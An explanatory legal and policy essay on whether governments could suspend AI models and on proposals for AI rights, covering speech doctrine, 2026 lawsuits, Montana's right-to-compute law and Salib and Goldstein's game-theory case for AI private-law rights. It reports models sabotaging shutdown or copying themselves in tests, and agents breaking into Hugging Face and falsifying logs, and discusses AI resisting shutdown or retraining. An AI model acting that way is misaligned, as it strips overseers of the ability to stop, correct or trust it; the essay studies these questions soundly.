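Courts apply strict scrutiny when the government restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve that interest, and the government usually loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions unrelated to content, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume. The government then needs an important interest, and the restriction must not burden much more speech than necessary. A prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, is harder to justify than a punishment afterwards. In 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart's test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

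**Withdrawing a model for its opinions.** A state attorney general who ordered a chatbot offline for criticising the governor would almost certainly lose in court. If the output is protected, the order punishes a viewpoint, which courts hardly ever allow. The order should also fail Salib's more lenient test, because disliking criticism is not a legitimate reason. The two approaches can give different results when the official cites a more respectable reason, such as inaccuracy. In Mandel's case, the Court accepted the government's stated reason, that he had broken the conditions of an earlier visit, and did not examine whether it was the real one. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would ask for evidence and ask why other chatbots, including less accurate ones and ones with friendlier opinions, had been left online.

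An order aimed at dangerous instructions rather than opinions still concerns content. Mark and Scher nonetheless expect that the government could restrict a model's help with biological weapons even under strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving disputes. But an order to suspend the whole model would be hard to defend in court if a filter could block the dangerous answers and leave the rest of the model running.

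If the government suspends a model because it broke into other systems, it can rely on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). A New York prosecutor wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year after an undercover deputy reported sex acts and solicitation of prostitution on the premises. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the First Amendment did not prevent the closure, because it was a response to illegal conduct and had nothing to do with the books. The owner could still sell them elsewhere. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the answer would be different if the prosecutor were using the nuisance law as a pretext for suppressing the books.

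Breaking into a computer network is illegal whoever does it, so an order to suspend a model for hacking resembles the bookshop closure. The developer might reply that a language model hacks by writing text, so the state is punishing it for its words. Mark and Scher admit that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw for these systems. But human hackers also type commands, and convicting them of hacking is not generally considered censorship.

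*Arcara* has two limits. The Court said that it would look more closely at a law that singles out people engaged in expression, and a developer could argue that an emergency statute covering only chatbots does so. State constitutions may also protect speech more than the federal one does. When the case returned to New York's highest court, the judges protected the bookshop under the state constitution because the prosecutor had not shown that arrests or a narrower court order would fail.

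If a judge did look more closely, *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) would probably help the government. Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law because the Chinese government might otherwise obtain the personal data of 170 million American users. The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw, which is much closer to an objection to content, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law to protect the data even without that concern. By that reasoning, a security order could survive even if some of its supporters also disliked what the model told people.

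The TikTok law let the app continue under a new owner. A suspension similarly lets a model return once the developer has fixed the fault. Deletion is permanent, so the government would have to explain why keeping the weights offline was not enough.

Even a shutdown order that courts eventually uphold might take effect too late. The Supreme Court treats the loss of free speech for even a short time as irreparable harm, so a judge who thinks the developer will probably win can block a suspension and leave the model running while the case continues. This danger is smaller when the government acts on clear evidence of illegal conduct and the law provides for a hearing within days. Courts can move quickly when they have to, as the Supreme Court did when it decided the TikTok case a week after hearing argument.

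Requiring a licence before a model is released is a prior restraint if the model's output is speech, but the Constitution allows some licences. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts have required, beginning with a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. The law must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. A scheme that applies regardless of what is said, like a permit for large gatherings in a park, needs fewer of these safeguards.

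One argument is that a test for scheming or power-seeking examines a model's conduct and not its opinions. The best reply is that the tests assess the text a model produces, and that training a model to pass them may change what it says about other subjects. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. A developer could use this result to argue that a safety licence that requires such tests indirectly shapes opinions. The government could answer that the developer chooses how to pass the test.

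Keeping research secret would be harder to justify. In the closest precedent, a federal judge in 1979 stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI and that courts would want hard evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This gives the government better evidence for a licensing scheme, but not for secrecy as extensive as that around nuclear weapons.

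### The lawsuits of 2026

The main speech dispute between an AI developer and the US government concerns the company's own speech rather than its model's output. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

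On 25 September a divided panel of a federal appeal court in Washington relied on national security grounds to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). According to the headline of a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, "not its speech" (Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

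Neither designation switches Claude off, but the litigation shows how a developer could fight an order that did. A company that claims retaliation has to show that it said something protected and that the government punished it for that. It does not have to prove that its model's output is speech. The government can win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. A regulator who suspends a model soon after its developer publicly attacks the regulator should expect this claim, and should have a record of the safety evidence from before the dispute.

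California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is more like the bookshop case. The state calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit followed the attack on Hugging Face, which the state says was foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on a speech defence. It would be weak against both claims, because hacking is conduct and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. It would be stronger if the state sought an order that went well beyond the dangerous conduct, such as one stopping OpenAI from publishing research.

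Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. One of them, The Alliance for Secure AI, also supported Ohio's House Bill 469. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's law against unfair business practices, and that no defendant had responded by 13 November. The practices the nonprofits challenge include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

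The First Amendment matters in this case even though the plaintiffs are private organisations, because a court order is an act of government. The companies could argue that a freeze would stop them from writing and discussing algorithms, activities that Mark and Scher think are probably protected. The nonprofits could reply that they want to stop a dangerous industrial process, and that the engineers may still write about it. An order banning training runs above a certain size would fit that reply better than one banning work on a subject.

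The same distinction would matter for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, because a ban on building a system is much easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing how to build one. The bill is not law, so nobody has had to defend it.

### Montana's right to compute

A state can also give owners a right against shutdown that does not depend on speech. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows the state and its local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.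 These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

Montana's statute imposes strict scrutiny whether or not a model's output is speech. A state agency that wanted to suspend a model because it might become dangerous would have to meet the same test as one that wanted to suspend it for its opinions. The right belongs to the people and companies that own or use the computers, not to the model, and the model's owner can still delete it at any time.

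The Montana bill originally required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to make sure they could disable it. Lawmakers dropped this duty and also made it harder for the state to order a shutdown. The final act requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator may write after putting the system into service. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* still describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which is no longer correct.

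The act has several limits. It protects only lawful uses, so it should not help the owner of a model that is breaking into other people's computers. It does not override federal law. Its definition of "government actions" covers laws, rules, permits and administrative practices but does not mention court orders, so a judge could probably still order a suspension in an ordinary lawsuit. The legislature can also amend the act by a simple vote, which it could not do to the First Amendment. Until it does, a Montana official who wants to stop a model that has not yet broken any law will need strong evidence of danger and an explanation of why a milder measure would not work.

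## The argument that AI rights would forfeit human control

Montana's right to compute belongs to the people and companies that own AI systems. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names four prominent figures who warn that humans would lose control of AI systems if the systems had rights of their own: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business. Bengio fears that the law would forbid shutting AI systems down, Harari that they would gain power through companies with no people in them, and Suleyman that systems trained to expect rights would be much harder to contain.

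### A right not to be switched off

Bengio told The Guardian in December 2025 that giving AI systems rights would mean people were not allowed to shut them down. He compared it to granting citizenship to extraterrestrials who turned out to have hostile intentions. His argument assumes that capable systems will try to avoid being shut down, and that the law would then protect them.

The first evidence that AI models resist shutdown came from staged tests. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio describes work by the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which models learned from their input files that a new version would replace them, and some tried to copy themselves to prevent it. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* that he had already listed self-preservation among the dangerous traits of current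 models when he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build "honest" AI. Another group, Palisade Research, found that several leading models of 2025 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and that OpenAI's o3 did so even when told to allow the shutdown. Critics called the work flawed, and Palisade published a follow-up in response, according to Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say*. Much of the dispute was about whether the models wanted to survive or were only trying to finish a task under confusing instructions.

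Since then, AI agents have evaded human control outside such tests. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposedly sealed off from the others, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke into Hugging Face and falsified their logs. The evaluator METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, and Suleyman reports that one was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Agents that will accept their own end for a score do not seem to be driven by a wish to survive. But a system that pursues any goal hard enough has a reason to avoid being stopped, and Bengio's argument requires only that AI systems resist, whatever the cause.

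Bengio's legal assumption is less secure, because a right to continued existence would not normally forbid suspension. But his example was citizenship, which suggests he was thinking of a natural person's full set of rights, including liberty. Those rights could also restrict monitoring. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that some safety monitoring might violate a model's rights, and that restrictions on what models may do could impinge on their freedom.

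Even if an AI system would eventually lose in court, asserting a right might delay its shutdown. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio said that people could not "just pull the plug" on an AI that had copied itself over many computers. If a system can do this within hours, a hearing the following week would be too late to prevent it. The danger arises only if the system can meet the conditions for an injunction and the judge is willing to keep it running in the meantime. If the government ordered the shutdown, a system with a natural person's status could also demand procedural due process, such as notice and a hearing before the state takes life, liberty or property. Alexander and Simon reply that these principles would still permit a reversible suspension in almost every case that matters for safety.

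### Companies without people

Harari and Tegmark made this argument at Davos in January 2026. Harari asked political leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. He pointed out that companies and rivers already have that status, but humans make their decisions, whereas an AI system could manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company by itself. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) quotes Harari's fear that such companies could become the most successful in the world, "lobbying politicians, suing you in court", with no human running them. Tegmark said that granting rights to robots would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy organisation that Tegmark founded and chairs.

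AI rights could weaken human control even without a ban on shutdown. An AI system that can own property and make contracts could earn money around the clock, spend it on more computing power, and pay for lawyers and lobbyists. Humans would keep the legal power to switch it off, but too many customers, employees and politicians might depend on it for them to use that power. QOSHE's *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), an opinion article originally in The Hill, likewise argues that AI quietly accumulating property, contracts and financial assets is a greater threat than AI escaping control.

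The argument assumes that AI systems would outcompete human businesses, keep their profits instead of passing them to human owners, and turn money into political influence. The assumption about political influence is easy to accept, since companies already do this. Whether the systems would keep their profits depends on how a legislature writes the law. If a human owner can take the profits and overrule the system, the arrangement amounts to a very profitable company with a human owner, which raises familiar problems of monopoly and inequality.

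Some critics think those familiar problems are the real ones. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, which they say have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters by giving capital more influence over politics and law. On their account, it is the machines' owners who gain from AI rights. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), a review of a book by Lisa Siraganian, raises similar suspicions about a remedy that attracts venture capitalists, environmentalists and opponents of abortion. Requiring every AI company to have a human owner would address Harari's fear but not the concerns of Birhane and colleagues, who want limits on the machines and accountability for the firms behind them.

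Companies without people already have political support. President Javier Milei of Argentina promoted "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026, though Brakel notes that Milei conceded real risks in letting AI systems use independent judgment in unpredictable settings.

### Rights for copies

Brakel's main objection is that AI systems can be copied. A developer can make thousands or millions of nearly identical copies of a model overnight, whereas there is only one of any given river, and a company acts only as fast as the people who direct it. "One person, one vote" works only because nobody can mass-produce persons. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election, so a company able to run 160 million copies of a model with the right to vote could outvote all of them.

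Copying matters much less for some other rights, such as property rights. A thousand copies that share a million dollars still have only a million dollars between them. Copying causes trouble when the law allots rights per person, as it does with votes, welfare payments and the amount each donor may give to a candidate. Freedom of speech is an intermediate case. Brakel expects AI systems with speech rights to flood public debate at almost no cost and to challenge even modest rules in court, such as a duty to label AI-generated content. But one system with enough computing power could do the same without making any legal copies of itself.

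Copies of an AI would each hold a separate right to continued existence only if they differed. An operator could probably delete 9,999 of ten thousand identical copies without violating that right. But if each agent with separate memories were a person, the operator would have to store them all and might need permission to merge or reset them. A duty to keep them all running would quickly become expensive.

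A legislature could deal with most of this by refusing AI systems the vote and other rights given to each person equally. It would also need a way to tell which copies count as the same claimant, which the A-corp proposal is meant to provide for companies. Brakel distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which adds political rights, and directs the objection about copies mainly at the thick kind. Brakel counts free speech as a thick right and says companies lack it, but American companies do have speech rights, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI system with an American company's rights would therefore already have some political rights.

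### Denying personhood, in law and in training

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states that "AI systems must not be granted legal personhood". More than 900 people have signed it, including Bengio and Suleyman, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Presidents Obama and Biden. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, announced the declaration in New Orleans on 4 March on behalf of faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive organisations.

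The declaration does not explain how personhood would endanger control. It has a separate off-switch principle, which requires that operators be able to shut down powerful systems promptly, and another principle that forbids designs that can resist shutdown. A government could adopt both and still let an AI system own a bank account. The principle that comes closest to linking personhood and control prohibits "societal lock-in", meaning AI development that irreversibly limits people's agency over their future. Giving AI systems rights that nobody could later withdraw would be an example of lock-in.

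Suleyman's essay of 16 September adds a danger that does not depend on the law. He objects to the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, which states that Claude's moral status is uncertain and that Anthropic takes the question seriously. Suleyman argues that a model trained on such a text will behave as though it is entitled to freedoms and protections, and that controlling a very capable system with that belief "may well be impossible". He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because any uncertainty Claude then expresses about its status repeats what it was taught in training.

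The charge of circularity is sound but limited. A judge who heard Claude say that it might deserve rights should give the statement little weight as evidence. Suleyman's prediction about behaviour is harder to assess. He asks readers to imagine the Hugging Face agents believing that their creators were unjustly imprisoning them. Such a belief could make a system behave worse, but those agents did a great deal of damage without any known grievance, so training a model to think it has no rights would not guarantee obedience. A nonpersonhood statute would not solve this problem either, because it governs courts and officials and leaves developers free to write whatever they like in a training document.

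### *The Rights Monster*

The fullest version of the argument is *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a working paper from November 2026 that draws on neuroscience and philosophy as well as law. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute. They consider natural and juridical personhood separately, and trace the difference to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote in about 1250 that a monastery could hold certain rights, but not the same kind as a human being, because it had no soul.

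Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a single conscious subject whose experiences persist over time and feel good or bad to it. They do not rule out artificial consciousness, but think the architecture of present neural networks makes it unlikely. Even a conscious model might fail their test because leading AI systems increasingly work as swarms, not as a single enduring self. If they are right, no current system deserves the rights to life and liberty, which would obstruct a shutdown most. That conclusion could change with the architecture, and it does not settle whether a conscious system without an enduring self could suffer.

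Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, a summary published on 2 December, that AI rights, even weak ones, inherently mean a loss of control, because rights exist to give their holders freedom from control and power to act. This claim is too broad. A right to payment for work restricts the customer who owes the money, not the operator who wants to switch the system off. Children have many rights but remain under their parents' control, and a state can dissolve a company even though it has a constitutional right to free speech.

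The paper's better argument is that small rights would lead to large ones. AI systems can argue their own case tirelessly, which a river cannot, and they are easy to mistake for people, so they could attract sympathy that companies rarely get. Hoel expects some of them to use almost any right they receive to "ratchet" towards the full status of a natural person, whether or not they deserve it. The premises are that the systems would want more rights, that the first right would give them money, publicity or access to courts to pursue the next, and that judges and legislators who had granted one right would find it hard to refuse another. Ehrett's warning that law develops by analogy supports the final premise.

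The history of American companies partly supports the slippery-slope argument, but it also shows that the expansion of rights can stop. The Supreme Court protected corporate spending on referendum campaigns in 1978 and on campaigns for and against candidates in 2010. Few people who chartered companies in 1800 would have expected either ruling. A few towns in Delaware, including Fenwick Island, even let companies that own property there vote in local elections. Yet the Court refused companies the privilege against self-incrimination in 1906, no company votes for president, and none has a right to life. Two centuries of lobbying and litigation by wealthy claimants did not make companies natural persons in law. Hoel and Aguirre could reply that companies never cried on the phone to a senator's office, as AI systems might. Nobody knows how much difference that would make.

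The paper's objection to "machine corporations" is that they bypass this slow process. Companies have already gained many of a person's rights, and in Hoel's view an AI system that runs a company inherits all of them, including the power to spend money on elections. Legally, the rights stay with the company, and under Delaware's draft bill its owner could retrain the AI system or dissolve the company. But if the owner never intervenes, the AI system decides in practice how the company uses its rights. The objection is therefore strongest against companies that nobody owns, and it applies equally to an ordinary firm whose directors approve whatever a program recommends.

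Hoel and Aguirre recommend that governments refuse to take even a first step toward AI rights, and that a natural person control every AI system. Requiring human control would help most with shutdown, and it would fill a gap in the four enacted nonpersonhood statutes. Hoel and Aguirre also want AI systems to be registered and their decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that companies cannot use the systems to avoid responsibility. Registration would help officials find the person who should receive a shutdown order, but it would miss systems that had copied themselves elsewhere. Readable decisions would be harder to achieve, because a model's written explanation may differ from what caused its behaviour.

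Their remaining recommendation is to build "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel presents this as a matter of moral consistency, since a society that intends to deny AI systems personhood should avoid making ones that might deserve it. But scientists disagree about which designs could be conscious, so a developer who follows the recommendation might choose the wrong theory and never find out.

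### What a narrow right would change

These mechanisms depend on different incidents of personhood. The table compares a right to continued existence with a right to sue for breach of contract, which is about as narrow as a useful right can be.

| Mechanism | Incidents it needs | Right to sue for breach of contract | Right to continued existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion becomes unlawful | Life or continued existence | No | Yes |
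| Legal process delays a shutdown | Standing or a guardian, and a right the shutdown might violate | Only if the contract promises continued operation or storage | Yes for deletion, less so for suspension |
| AI systems gather wealth | Property and contract | Yes, if they may keep what they win | No |
| Copies multiply rights-holders | Any right allotted per head | More lawsuits, but no more money owed | Yes, for copies with separate memories |
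| One concession leads to another | Any right, if it brings money or publicity | Possibly | Possibly |
| Rights are hard to withdraw | Constitutional rights or a natural person's status | A legislature could usually repeal it for future contracts | Yes, if it comes with natural personhood |

The wealth mechanism and a legal bar on deletion therefore come from different rights, and citing the second as a reason against the first is misleading. Alexander and Simon's *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* makes the related argument that only natural personhood raises the problem of the off-switch, because governments can dissolve the companies they create. That is right about legal entitlement, but dissolution can be slow, as the NRA's case showed, and it leaves the software running.

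An AI bookkeeper whose only legal power was to sue clients who do not pay could not sue its operator, who is not a client, so the operator could suspend or delete it at any time. But if the operator deleted it in the middle of a lawsuit, the client would escape the debt, and a judge might be tempted to order the operator to keep the weights until the case was over. That would be a small example of Hoel and Aguirre's ratchet. A legislature could prevent it with a one-sentence rule that the claim passes to the operator on deletion and that no court may delay a shutdown to preserve the claim. People who think this rule would survive years of lobbying can accept narrow rights with some confidence, but those who doubt it have a reason to refuse even the bookkeeper's right to sue.

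A separate problem is whether a state could withdraw rights it had granted to AI systems. Harari warned in Davos that in ten years it would be too late to decide whether AI systems should be persons, because others would already have decided. In 1819 the US Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not rewrite Dartmouth College's charter, because the charter was a contract. States learned to reserve the power to amend or repeal the corporate charters they granted afterwards. A law giving AI systems commercial rights could reserve the same power, which a state could not do with a natural person's rights. Taking away property the systems had already earned might still require compensation.

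Some writers would give AI systems only commercial rights, at least for now. In *Personhood for digital minds is good*, Harsimony (2026) proposes granting market rights and liability now and leaving voting for later. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AI systems the private-law rights that companies already have would make conflict between humans and AI less likely. Both proposals avoid the ways of losing control that depend on AI having a right to life or a vote, but they accept the one Harari fears most, which works through commercial rights.

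### Would refusal be unjust, or provoke resistance?

The case against AI rights changes if some future system is a person. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) considers machines whose personhood reasonable people dispute. Giving them full rights may sacrifice human interests for machines that feel nothing, but refusing may mean enslaving and killing persons. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) likewise hold that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

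Delay in deciding whether AI systems have moral status also favours their owners. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* quotes the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan's prediction that if a language model patiently explained why it believed it was sentient, people would go on using it as a tool "without so much as a hiccup". The essay concludes that society must settle the question before it comes to depend on robot slaves. *Tool or Colleague?* opposes personhood for AI but reports Samir Chopra and Laurence White's charge that refusing it to a qualified system would be chauvinistic.

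Suleyman answers that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness probably arises only in living things, but concedes that the science is unsettled. Hoel and Aguirre answer more carefully that current systems lack the kind of consciousness that personhood requires. The declaration's answer, which does not depend on what present systems are like, is that developers should not design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* reads this as a call not to build sentient ones. This is the most attractive of the three answers, since nobody wrongs a being that never exists, but it works only if every developer complies and can tell which designs to avoid. If one built such a system anyway, the declaration would still forbid giving it personhood, even though the system would deserve it by the declaration's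 own standard. Alexander and Simon take no position on whether to build such systems, and describe a ban as plan A and their own proposal as plan B.

The other objection is that refusing all rights would make capable systems more dangerous. After Bengio's interview, Jacy Reese Anthis of the Sentience Institute told The Guardian that humans could not safely coexist with digital minds if the relationship was one of control and coercion. In *On Suleyman's Conjecture*, Battelle (2026) reports a blunter version heard in Silicon Valley, that denying AI systems rights risks a confrontation humans would lose. Battelle finds this reasoning repellent. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes how conflict might start when AI systems ask for the right to own property or bring legal claims, and people take the request as a sign of dangerous goals and respond with tighter control.

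Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of models it retires, partly because of "shutdown-avoidant behaviors," according to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*. The promise gives a model less reason to resist suspension without giving it any legal right, and Anthropic can still take the model out of service.

Opponents of AI rights reply that concessions strengthen a system that is already hostile, a point Bengio makes by comparison with extraterrestrials. Suleyman would add that concessions teach models to expect more. A credible promise to preserve a system might help if it resists shutdown to avoid deletion. But if shutdown would interfere with some other goal, money and legal standing would mostly help the system reach that goal. The Hugging Face attack looks more like the second case. Those agents were trying to find out how their test was scored, and a promise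 to store their weights safely would have given them no reason to stop.

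## The proposal to give AI private-law rights for the sake of human safety

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for torts, as companies can. They argue that these rights would make people safer because a system with something to lose has less reason to attack them. The argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

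The proposal concerns AI systems that can reason strategically and have goals that partly conflict with human goals. The systems must also be "moderately" powerful, meaning that people cannot reliably control them but could still do them significant damage in a war.

### Why attack is the better choice for both sides

Under present law, a developer owns its AI system. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer will want to switch off or retrain the first system. Like Bengio, the two authors expect such a system to resist. The police and the courts would side with the owner, so the system also has a reason to disable people in general. Everybody therefore shares the risk of retaliation for a shutdown that benefits the developer.

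Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humanity and a misaligned AI. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human "attack" includes shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
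| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever the humans do, and the same is true for the humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

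The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. It assumes that the winner can use what the loser would have used, and that striking first is better than defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real game could be different, such as one in which neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game to escape. If the real game is easier to escape, humans have less to gain from granting rights.

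### Why a right against shutdown would do little alone

The obvious remedy is to give the AI a right not to be deleted, permanently switched off or given new goals. Salib and Goldstein model this by letting the humans exploit the AI, making it work almost entirely for them, without destroying it. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and the humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Oddly, though, if the humans stopped exploiting the AI, it would do better to attack them.

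The peace is also fragile, because it lasts only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and the humans get more than 3,000. That is possible when they have 5,000 to divide, as in the first table. If a successful one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, there would be too little to satisfy both, and no version of the right would work.

Even where the payoffs make peace possible, the AI might not trust humans to keep their promise, because they give something up whenever they honour the right. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win, and the AI can work this out.

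### How contracts change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary trade between people and AI. People might supply computing power, for example, and the AI might design a vaccine in return. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

Without courts, such a deal is a small prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the victim can sue, the cheater pays damages and legal costs and ends up with 2, so both sides do better by performing.

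A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and can fight only once. After 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001. The larger game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI keeps trading | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Contracts make peace the best outcome, and attacking is no longer always the better choice. But if each side expects the other to attack, both will still attack, because getting 1,000 is better than getting nothing.

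In the calculation, a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later deals would generally just mean that more of them were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000, and attacking still has the higher payoff. With these payoffs, the discount has to stay below 0.06 per cent per deal. More valuable deals would allow a larger discount, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it next year has little reason to value deals ten years away.

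There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) says that this dynamic "is why" economically interdependent countries fight less, while the 2026 article by the same two authors says more cautiously that it "may be why".

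The other two rights support the first. Without property rights, an owner could confiscate whatever the AI earned, and without tort claims, anyone could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation on political rights and think rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would make humans less safe.

### What the rights would do to an owner's power

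The article does not say when a developer may delete an AI that holds these rights. Deletion could be grounds for a tort claim, however, because the article treats such claims as a protection against people who "intentionally or recklessly destroy AIs" and says they would provide compensation for harm to the AI or its property.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) pressed Salib on what the package includes. Salib answered that an AI cannot bargain meaningfully if a company may direct all of its time. By analogy with claims for wrongful death, he would add "an entitlement not to be simply turned off". He accepted that developers would no longer have sole control over when their AI systems run, and that the companies would find this radical. The full package therefore contains something close to a right against shutdown, although the article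 rejects such a right as a solution by itself.

The proposal is less clear about retraining. Retraining counts as an attack in the game, and Salib told Filan that changing a system's weights is plausibly the same as turning it off, depending on what the system expects to become. The proposal's logic therefore requires some protection against retraining. But the article does not specify whether changing an AI's weights without its consent would be a tort, or whether a developer could correct a dangerous fault over the AI's objection.

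The article does not discuss temporary suspension under the private-law package either. The right against shutdown that it considers and rejects covers only permanent shutdown. A suspended AI would miss its deadlines and might owe its customers damages, so it could have a claim for lost income. The article leaves open whether a court should let the suspension continue while that claim is pending.

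The proposal would still allow AI systems to be monitored. The law could require them to keep records of their computing, cooperate with inspectors and hand over copies of their weights. Salib told Filan that monitoring could work like law enforcement, as long as it was not used to make the AI do only what its owner wanted. People could also pay an AI to accept closer monitoring.

An AI that breaks the law could lose money or be barred from certain transactions, as a court might disbar a dishonest lawyer. Salib said in the interview that it could still be turned off as an extreme punishment. He and Goldstein also expect that if AI systems tried to overpower humanity, people would unite against them and the rights would not stand in the way. However, Salib and Goldstein do not say which official or court would order a shutdown, what standard of proof would apply, or whether anyone could stop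 the system before a hearing, which are serious omissions in a proposal about safety.

### Which systems would qualify

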